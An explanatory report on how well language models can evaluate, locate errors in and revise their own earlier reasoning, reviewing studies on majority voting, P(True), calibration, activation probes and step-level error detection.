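# Can language models judge their own earlier reasoning? Self-evaluation and meta-reasoning without retraining

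## What does it mean for a model to judge its own reasoning?

Self-evaluation means asking a large language model to judge an answer it produced earlier. The judgement may be a verdict ("correct" or "incorrect"), a score, or a choice among several answers. The method is practical because it needs no answer key, human marker or second model. Researchers have long disagreed about how reliable the results are, partly because they use the same words for different procedures.

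### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the context, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

The software can either take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls the draw. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) explains that a higher temperature moves probability away from the most probable token, while a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Because of sampling, the same question can yield different answers, and a single different digit early on changes the context for everything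 that follows.

Most models do better on multi-step problems if they first write out their working, called a chain of thought. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car park with 3 cars where 2 more arrive, and asks how many cars there are. A direct reply is "5". A chain of thought states that there are 3 cars already, 2 more arrive, and 3 + 2 = 5. The steps enter the context, so the final answer can build on them.

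Wang and colleagues then sampled 40 chains per question and kept the most common final answer, a method known as self-consistency or majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote can succeed even where the model is usually wrong. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model gets 30% of its chains right, and the right answer still wins if the wrong chains scatter over many different answers. If most chains make the same mistake, the vote returns the wrong answer. Majority vote is a useful baseline for methods in which the model judges its own reasoning, because here the model judges nothing and a few lines of code count the answers.

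A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn a context into probabilities. A model is "frozen" if its weights haven't been changed for the judging task, though it may have had extensive training before that, including training to follow instructions. The same model answers and judges, and only the prompt differs.

### Four things to ask of an earlier answer

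A shop has 40 pencils, sells 16, and then receives 3 boxes of 12. How many pencils does it have now? The right answer is 60. Suppose a model samples the chain of thought "40 − 16 = 34; 3 × 12 = 36; 34 + 36 = 70". That chain, with its answer, is a candidate, and one can ask the model to do four things with it.

The model can give a verdict, which here should be "incorrect". *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used a typical set-up in which the prompt contains the problem and the proposed solution, and the model reasons in writing before ending with "correct" or "incorrect".

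It can look for the faulty step. This is more demanding, because the line that produces the wrong answer, 70, is a correct addition. The error is in the first subtraction and carries through to the last line.

A model can revise its answer after reviewing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the usual sequence of three prompts, which ask the model to answer the question, review its answer and report any problems, then answer again using the review. They call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information about whether its first answer was right. Some experiments provide that information through an oracle label, where the experimenter uses the known correct answer to decide when to stop the revising. Whether revision helps without oracle labels is an empirical question, and a good review does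 not guarantee a good second answer.

Finally, a model can choose between several candidate answers. Suppose four samples end in 60, 70, 60 and 36 (the last chain added only one box). A majority vote returns 60 because two chains agree. A model asked to choose reads the candidates and picks one, so in principle it could pick a right answer that appeared only once, or reject one that appeared three times. Alazraki and Rei (2024), in *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models*, tried presenting the candidates to a frozen model both as lettered options to score and as hints for an answer that the model writes freely.

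These tasks are easy to confuse, but a model could be good at one and poor at another. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, uses "self-correction" only for methods that rewrite a response. It excludes majority voting and ranking, which only select among existing responses.

Alazraki and Rei call their second phase meta-reasoning, meaning reasoning over the previous reasoning process. The term fits all four tasks, but other papers use it for a decision made before or during the work. In *Meta Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) give the model seven reasoning methods, have it rate from 1 to 7 how well each suits the question, and then have it apply the highest-rated one. The model has no earlier answer to judge when it chooses. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers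 and colleagues (2024) apply an older idea from artificial intelligence, that further computation is worth doing only if its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses. They train the model to stop reasoning when continuing isn't worthwhile, so their model isn't frozen. Results about picking a method are little evidence of whether a model can spot an error in its earlier reasoning, such as 40 − 16 = 34.

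### The earlier answer is ordinary text

People who check their own work can often remember doing it. A frozen model asked about the pencil problem in a fresh prompt has no record of having solved it except whatever text the prompt contains. The candidate answer usually appears between the question and the instruction to judge, just as an answer from someone else would.

In a continuing conversation, the one explicit sign of who wrote a message is its header. Chat software divides the context into messages and puts a header on each to mark it as coming from the user, the assistant (the model) or the system. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text under each header in turn and asked 25 openly available models who had written it. Seven recognised the messages under the assistant header as their own. They did so even when they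 had not written the text, so they were detecting the header.

Whether a model corrects an error can depend on whether the error is presented as its own or as the user's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error, which could be as simple as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. Across 14 models without special training in long reasoning, the rate of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's turn. These planted errors were easy, since the models mostly had the knowledge to fix them. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

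Without a header, a model can identify a text's author only from its style and content. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which of the ten had written a given passage. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. That result depends on the format. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found that models do better when they compare two texts side by side than when they assess one alone, and that some can recognize their own text well enough to be useful. They also found that models tend to claim whichever text they rate more highly, which can look like recognition when the model is the better writer.

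*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's next-token predictions are more concentrated after text it generated itself than after text from other models. So a model can react differently to its own writing without being able to identify it as its own. In most self-evaluation experiments, the model is like an examiner marking an unsigned exam whose writer shares the examiner's habits.

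### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for self-evaluation rests on the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many numbers against many constraints, but checking a filled-in grid means reading each row, column and box once. Computer science has a formal counterpart in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check even where nobody knows a quick way to find them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the argument to chains of thought, where a solver has to discover a consistent sequence of steps from start to finish, but a checker only has to test whether each step follows.

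Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that some claims are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, for example, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. The pencil problem is like the addition, because the obvious way to check 40 − 16 = 34 is to do the subtraction again.

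Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, raise a deeper objection to the complexity argument, which concerns the steps an algorithm needs. They argue that if a language model answers by something closer to approximate retrieval of what it met in training, the formal difficulty of a task should hardly affect how well the model performs. The objection has force even for readers who don't accept this picture of how models work. A short program can check a map colouring by looping over every border and comparing two colours, and it will never miss one. A language model has to carry out the same loop in generated text, where any step can go wrong. So even when a task allows an easy check, whether a given model performs that check has to be measured, and the results vary. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which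 one model was no better at checking than at answering factual questions, and other work in which models generated better than they verified.

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer in the first place. The weights are the same both times, so a second pass may seem unable to improve on the first.

Sampling partly explains how a model could find fault with its own answer. Each answer is one draw from the many the model could have given, and the right one may have been nearly as probable. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined false answers from 18 models and found that in 16% to 47% of the cases from instruction-trained models, the correct concept still had a probability of at least 0.2 when the model committed to a wrong one.

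The order in which a model writes also helps explain why it can make an error that it later recognizes. Zhang and colleagues asked two 2023 OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, questions such as whether 9677 is prime. The models nearly always wrote "Yes" or "No" before any working. After wrongly answering "No", GPT-4 justified the answer with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. When shown each false claim on its own in a new session, ChatGPT identified 67% as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. Checking a single claim was a smaller task, and the model's earlier answer was no longer in the context. The effect persists in later models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also traces lasting errors to models conditioning on their own output, and reports that the problem grows with model size.

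So a second look can in principle find something the first attempt missed. It probably won't help where the model has a firm misconception, because the weights that produced the mistake will also tend to make the model accept it on review. The 67% and 87% also don't measure how often a model wrongly rejects true claims. Every claim in that test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

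### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can go wrong in two ways, and a single accuracy figure hides which. The false acceptance rate, written *a*, is the share of wrong candidates that the judge calls right. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of right candidates that it calls wrong. A third number, *p*, describes the solver: the share of its answers that are right before any checking. Together they determine precision, the share of accepted answers that are right:

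precision = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

The numerator counts the right answers that pass the check, and the denominator counts all the answers that pass, right or wrong. With *p* = 0.6, *r* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.4, a hundred answers divide as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Precision is 54/70, or about 0.77. Someone who uses only the accepted answers is right 77% of the time instead of 60%. Lu and colleagues call this 17-point difference the verifier gain. But 30 questions now have no accepted answer and need a fresh attempt.

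The same judge's precision changes with the solver's accuracy. If *a* and *r* stay the same but only 20% of the solver's answers are right, precision is 0.36, so most of the answers the judge accepts are wrong. If 90% are right, precision is about 0.95. A precision figure therefore means little without the solver's accuracy.

Real judges differ widely in their error rates. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a language model checked 100 of its own plans for stacking blocks. It rejected only 1 of the 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, giving a precision of 59%, against 55% without the check. (The procedure stopped as soon as the model accepted a plan, so the sample leans towards accepted plans.) In a later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a language model judging answers to the MATH-500 set of competition problems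 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If the solver were right 60% of the time, that judge would reach a precision of about 79%, close to the worked example. The lean towards acceptance is common but not universal. In the same review, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained specifically to score mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

Papers define "positive" differently. For Lu and colleagues, a positive is a correct solution, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepted. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) counts an error as the positive, so the same event is a false negative. The meaning of "precision" changes too. In the table above, precision at detecting errors, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 24/30, or 0.8. Recall, the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, is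 24/40, or 0.6. From here on, this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" regardless of each paper's terms, and "precision" always refers to the accepted answers.

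## Can a model tell whether an answer it has just given is right?

A language model can usually tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance, but it tends to accept too many of the wrong ones. How many it accepts depends on the model, the kind of question and how the model is asked.

### Ways of asking for a verdict

Take the wrong pencil answer, 70. One method is to put the question and the answer in a prompt, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. If "True" has 0.45 and "False" has 0.15, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the model's confidence in 70 is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. Researchers call this number P(True). It requires access to token probabilities, which most deployed models do not expose, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

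Another method is asking the model to write its confidence as a number or a phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its previous answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for a probability below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for one above 0.9. This method works with any model that can follow the instruction.

The model can also reason about the answer before writing "correct" or "incorrect". This lets it redo the subtraction, but it takes more compute and gives only a yes or no, without a degree of confidence. Reading the token probability at the end doesn't supply one. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has named an answer in its reasoning, that sentence skews the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

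### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A model that gets 60% of questions right and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers to trust.

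A separate measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well a model's scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* in each answer and the outcome *c*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

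Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a model that always reports a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of which are right. Three patterns of confidence would score as follows.

| Confidence in the 6 right answers | Confidence in the 4 wrong answers | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.32 |
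| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |

The model that reports 0.99 for right answers and 0.9 for wrong ones separates them perfectly, so someone who accepted only answers scored above 0.95 would never accept a wrong one. Its Brier score is still worse than if it always reported 0.5, because 0.9 is far too high for wrong answers.

### The first tests of P(True)

The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They tested four models of 800 million to 52 billion weights, which had been trained to continue text but not yet trained to act as assistants. The models answered trivia questions, filled in missing words, did arithmetic, worked through GSM8K word problems and wrote short Python programs. Each model then gave P(True) for one of its own sampled answers.

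Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than the models' answers as a whole. The gap grew with model size, which Kadavath and colleagues read as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. Part of that growth would occur even if checking didn't improve, because the gap also depends on how often the solver is right. The judge in the earlier worked example added 17 points for a solver that is right 60% of the time, but with the same error rates it would add only 6 for one that is right 5% of the time. Better evidence comes from a test in which models of each size judged answers from models of every size. The larger judges separated right from wrong better even on the same answers.

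The cross-test also showed that answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model was judging. A model's own answers are harder for it to judge because it has just produced them as plausible answers, so they may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated. It was typically near 0.5, and for arithmetic nearly every answer scored above 0.5, right or wrong. Adding 20 worked examples of such judgements (few-shot prompting) improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Good Brier scores could also be misleading, because on hard tasks the smallest models got them by giving almost every answer a P(True) near 0, which was accurate only because almost all their answers were wrong.

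The models judged an answer better when the prompt also included other sampled answers. One example prompt contains the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" and five sampled answers, including James Monroe once and Thomas Jefferson twice. The model must then judge whether James Monroe is right. The list provides some of the information a majority vote would use, but the model has to weigh the answers itself.

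This helped significantly on short answers but less on programs and worked GSM8K solutions. The likely reason, at least for programs, is that disagreement between answers is weaker evidence of an error when the answers are long. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that larger models often write several different correct programs for one task, whereas a question like "Who was the third president?" has only one correct answer.

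They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model predicted this well for new trivia questions (AUROC 0.864) but much less well for GSM8K math problems (0.624).

Nearly all models in use today have had further training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested such models and found them badly calibrated, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this.

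### When the self-check beats the original probability

P(True) requires a second pass through the model, while the probability the model assigned to its answer is already available from the first pass. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the two on multiple-choice questions with five small open models. The models wrote no reasoning. They scored each option by how probable its wording was after the question, and the highest-scoring option counted as the answer.

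Two methods of computing that score are common. One adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, which puts long options at a disadvantage. The other divides that sum by the number of tokens. The table gives the AUROC of each signal on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to elicit common misconceptions.

| Model | ARC: self-check | ARC: average | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum |
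|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check clearly beat both likelihoods for the two Qwen models and Phi-2. On TruthfulQA, it lost to the summed likelihood for every model, and TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This fits the expectation that a model with a firm misconception will repeat it when checking its answer, although the two question sets differ in other ways too. Wording also mattered more on TruthfulQA, where rephrasing the check as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's score from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod therefore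 calls self-verification a "conditional confidence signal", whose value depends on the task, the model, the prompt and the alternative it is compared with.

Such a signal can help decide when a model should decline to answer. If Qwen-7B answers only the half of the ARC questions it is most confident about, 12.1% of its answers are wrong when confidence is measured by the self-check, and 14.8% when it is measured by summed likelihood. If it answers 80% of the questions, summed likelihood does better, with 23.5% wrong against 27.1% for the self-check. The comparison isn't quite even, because summed likelihood was also used to choose the answers it rated, while the self-check rated answers chosen by average likelihood.

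The poor results of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, are only weak evidence that such training harms self-evaluation. The set-up gave the model no chance to reason, and it got only 27.8% of the ARC questions right, close to the score expected from guessing among four options.

### Stated confidence changes too little with difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and registered their analysis plan in advance. In most tests, the models gave a confidence level with each answer. Their average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic problems from law school admission tests, and most were underconfident on easier science trivia.

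To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also estimated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official US life tables supplied the actual probabilities. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the actual probability did. On average, they reported 34.2% for the 1-year range, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, when it was 92.0%.

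The five reasoning models tracked the difficulty much better than the other six models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. The reasoning models were also mostly larger or newer, so their training may not explain the whole difference. However, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models facing trick questions can become more confident as they reason for longer, without becoming correspondingly more accurate.

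### A visible chain of thought can persuade the judge

A judge that sees only the answer "70" has to solve the pencil problem itself. If it also sees the step "40 − 16 = 34", it could catch the mistake or follow the reasoning to the same wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed ten judges the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them.

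Tu and colleagues tested judges on answers to 500 factual questions from Natural Questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers and got 23.2% of them right. The paper reports errors as shares of all answers. The results below convert those shares to false acceptance and false rejection rates for four of the judges.

| Judge | False acceptance, answer only | False acceptance, with chain | False rejection, answer only | False rejection, with chain |
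|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it became so lenient that its precision fell from 34% to 25%, barely above the 23% it would get by accepting every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter, and its precision rose from 49% to 69%, but it also rejected almost half of the right answers.

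The wording of the test probably inflates the number of those rejections. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise, so an answer that seemed probably right could still count as rejected. They also had to reply without writing any reasoning first.

On easy questions, the same leniency can look like an improvement. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of a GSM8K sample. When it judged those answers, seeing the chains raised its share of correct verdicts from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it accepted nearly every answer. That included 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without the chains. On a set of MATH-500 answers, half of them right, seeing the chains lowered its share of correct verdicts from 67.9% to 57.9%.

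Chains from a stronger model also led stronger judges to accept more wrong answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the factual questions, its chains raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's false acceptance rate from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o's from 17% to 87%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 judged its own answers, its rate rose from 18% to 94%. Tu and colleagues suggest that its chains look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

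They then tested how far the verdict depends on the way a chain reads. Into the chains they inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit. The questions and answers stayed the same. With these sentences at the start, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.0% of the answers instead of 91.0%, and GPT-4o 18.4% instead of 48.6%. At the end of the chain, the same sentences had a much smaller effect. Since a digression about the Earth's orbit has no bearing on whether an answer is right, the judges were partly grading the prose. (Finding the faulty line in a chain is a harder task than giving a verdict on the whole.)

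Whether the judge wrote the reasoning chain itself hardly seems to matter. In another test on factual questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it gave the answer and verdict in a single response. When it judged such answers in a separate prompt, it accepted 61.7% with the chain visible and 53.7% without it. Qwen3-14B accepted 71.5% in a single response and 70.9% in a separate prompt with the chain. Qwen3-32B was slightly stricter in a single response, at 79.5% against 83.9%. So seeing a chain made the smallest model more lenient, but having written it added no measurable leniency. Tsui found that models often leave errors in their own turn uncorrected, which need not conflict with these results because Tsui measured whether the model went on to reach the right answer.

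### Confidence forms before anyone asks for it

A model's written verdict is a small part of what it computes about an answer. For each token, the model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 activations per token at each layer. Without changing the model, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict something, such as whether the answer is right.

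Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used probes and other methods to find out when Gemma forms its confidence in a trivia answer. They focused on the line break right after the answer. A model's computation at any token can't draw on later tokens, so at the line break Gemma has processed the question and the full answer, but not the request to rate its confidence. The activations there already contained information about the rating it would give.

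To check whether Gemma uses this information, the researchers swapped activations between questions. They took the activations at the line break after an answer Gemma had rated low and put them in the same place after one it had rated high. Gemma's stated confidence in the second answer fell, though the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised it. Swapping between two answers with similar ratings had much less effect.

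Stated confidence also reflected more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

A model can doubt an answer it has just preferred partly because checking an answer is a different computation from writing it. Under greedy decoding, every token in the answer was the most probable one when the model wrote it, so those choices can't show that another answer would have been better. Once the answer is complete, the model can process it together with the question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares writing and checking an answer to recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise that "Sydney" is wrong.

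Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, got 75.5% right, and then judged each of its answers with "Y" or "N". It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy to about 82%.

Much of the problem was a bias towards "Y". A yes-or-no verdict depends both on how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones and on how much doubt it needs before saying "no". Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an unbiased judge with Gemma's ability to separate them would accept about 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The bias shrank when Gemma judged wrong answers supplied by the researchers. Gemma also detected those errors more easily, especially when the answer was far-fetched. This agrees with what Kadavath and colleagues found about a model's own answers.

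The written verdict also loses detail, since a P(True) of 0.55 and one of 0.97 both become "True". A probe can use these finer differences, and at the line break it predicted Gemma's later verdict almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers alone, it predicted which ones Gemma would accept with an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.715 for the best combination of token probabilities and stated confidence. These figures measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often wrong, rather than whether the answer is right. The probe also weakly predicted which changed answers would be right (0.614), while the model's outward signals did not.

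The gap can be wider in other models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier tests in which stated confidence was near chance at separating right from wrong answers, while probes on the same questions reached 0.6 to 0.8. Such comparisons favour the probe somewhat, because it was trained on labelled examples and the model gives its written verdict without that training. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In an experiment with Gemma, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues scrambled the answer so that the model could no longer detect errors, then restored the original activations at one token. Restoring them at the line break recovered about 74% of the lost ability, but restoring them at the next token recovered none, even though a probe could predict the verdict from that token.

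### Does a probe detect the truth or the model's opinion?

A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones may instead learn something that usually accompanies being right, such as the model's own judgement of the answer. That judgement is correct on most questions, so a high score can't show whether the probe detects correctness or the model's judgement.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where a model misjudges its own answer. Four open models with up to 14 billion weights answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times per question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept only confident judgements, where the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The remaining cases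 included right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

The probe was a direction in activation space, computed as the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. It did not use the model's judgements. If it tracked the truth, it should score right answers the model had rejected above wrong answers the model had endorsed. But when Lu derived the direction from one subject and tested it on the other, the endorsed wrong answers scored higher in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874 in their favour.

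Lu also used the judgements to compute separate directions for the model's opinion and actual correctness. The opinion direction carried over from one subject to the other in every model, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction ranked the conflicting answers the wrong way round every time, with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441. Differences in answer length or in the probability of the answer's wording did not explain the pattern. The one exception within a single subject was Llama-3.1-8B, whose correctness direction worked on mathematics.

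These were simple linear probes, so the results don't rule out a better one, and Lu selected the conflicting cases, so the results don't show how common such cases are. But a second signal would need to catch wrong answers that the model confidently judges correct, and a probe that tracks the model's judgment will tend to repeat those mistakes.

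## Can it find the step where its reasoning went wrong?

A verdict of "incorrect" on the pencil answer doesn't identify the line to change. To fix its answer deliberately, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the first wrong step and repair it. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, and in early tests the weak point was locating the first wrong step.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

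The faulty chain has three steps:

1. 40 − 16 = 34
2. 3 × 12 = 36
3. 34 + 36 = 70

A model can detect the error without locating it. If it solves the problem again and gets 60, it has good reason to reject 70, but it may identify step 3 as the error because that is where 70 appears. If it keeps steps 1 and 2 and redoes the rest, it will get 70 again. Another model might correctly flag step 1 but replace 34 with 26 and get 62. A model can also repair an error it never detected. It might accept 70 when asked whether the answer is right, yet write 60 when asked to solve the problem again, only because it samples a new chain of reasoning.

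Researchers usually ask for the first wrong step because they disagree about how to mark later ones. The grading prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) accepts valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result, so step 3 counts as correct. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built from frontier models' answers to recent Olympiad problems, marks any step derived from a mistake as wrong, including step 3. Step 1 is the first error under both rules.

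Finding the first error is harder than judging single steps, because the judge must also correctly accept every step before it. A judge with an independent 87% chance of being right about each step gets four in a row right only 57% of the time. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) measured both abilities on 100 synthetic chains of 7 to 10 steps. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 57.5% of chains. On the same two measures, Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1% and 82.5%, and GPT-4o scored 47.9% and 16.0%.

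### Early tests of location and repair

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 chains of thought written by Google's PaLM 2. The tasks were sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing sequences of brackets. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked the first mistake in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked most of the bracket chains. The mistakes can be spotted without expertise. For example, while sorting four words, PaLM 2 left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

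Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% when it judged one step at a time and 39.8% when it read the whole chain and named a step. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own chains, scored between 17% and 25% depending on the prompt.

Having GPT-4 reason about each step, instead of just answering yes or no, raised its score on tracking objects from 65% to 91% but lowered it on logical deduction from 68% to 10%. The more elaborate prompts also led models to report mistakes in reasoning chains that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra judgement adds another chance of a false alarm.

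To test repair, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. Software kept the steps before it, sampled a different version of the wrong step, and let the model finish the chain. Depending on the task, this fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. A chain can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. When the software picked the location at random, it fixed 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong. So resampling a step repairs some errors by luck, but using the true location fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many.

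Even when the model is given the true location of each error, the benefit depends on how often it was right to begin with. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on tracking objects, the method would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. When they simulated imperfect locations, the gains outweighed the losses on most tasks once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right, a higher share than GPT-4 located correctly.

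Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, asked models to mark 2,999 solutions to school word problems. MetaMath-7B, a small mathematics model, wrote the solutions, and about half were wrong. The judge had to give a verdict, name the first wrong step and explain the mistake. A single score combines the three:

MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × step accuracy + 0.5 × reason accuracy

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the judge's verdicts match the correct ones, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The other two terms are the share of wrong solutions where the judge named the step containing the error, and the share where it also explained the error correctly.

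GPT-4-Turbo had the highest score, 50.5 out of 100. It rejected 92% of the wrong solutions but found the first wrong step in 49% of them, and it also rejected 31% of the right solutions. Step accuracy can be misleading on its own because it covers only wrong solutions. For example, Llama 3 8B found the first wrong step in 29% of the wrong solutions but rejected 97% of the right ones.

The verdicts were also sensitive to the prompt. Adding three worked examples, two with right solutions and one with a wrong one, made most models more lenient. With the examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted 60% of right solutions, up from 16%, and 34% of wrong ones, up from 6%. Some specialised mathematics models scored near zero because they solved the problem instead of marking the solution, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could find errors.

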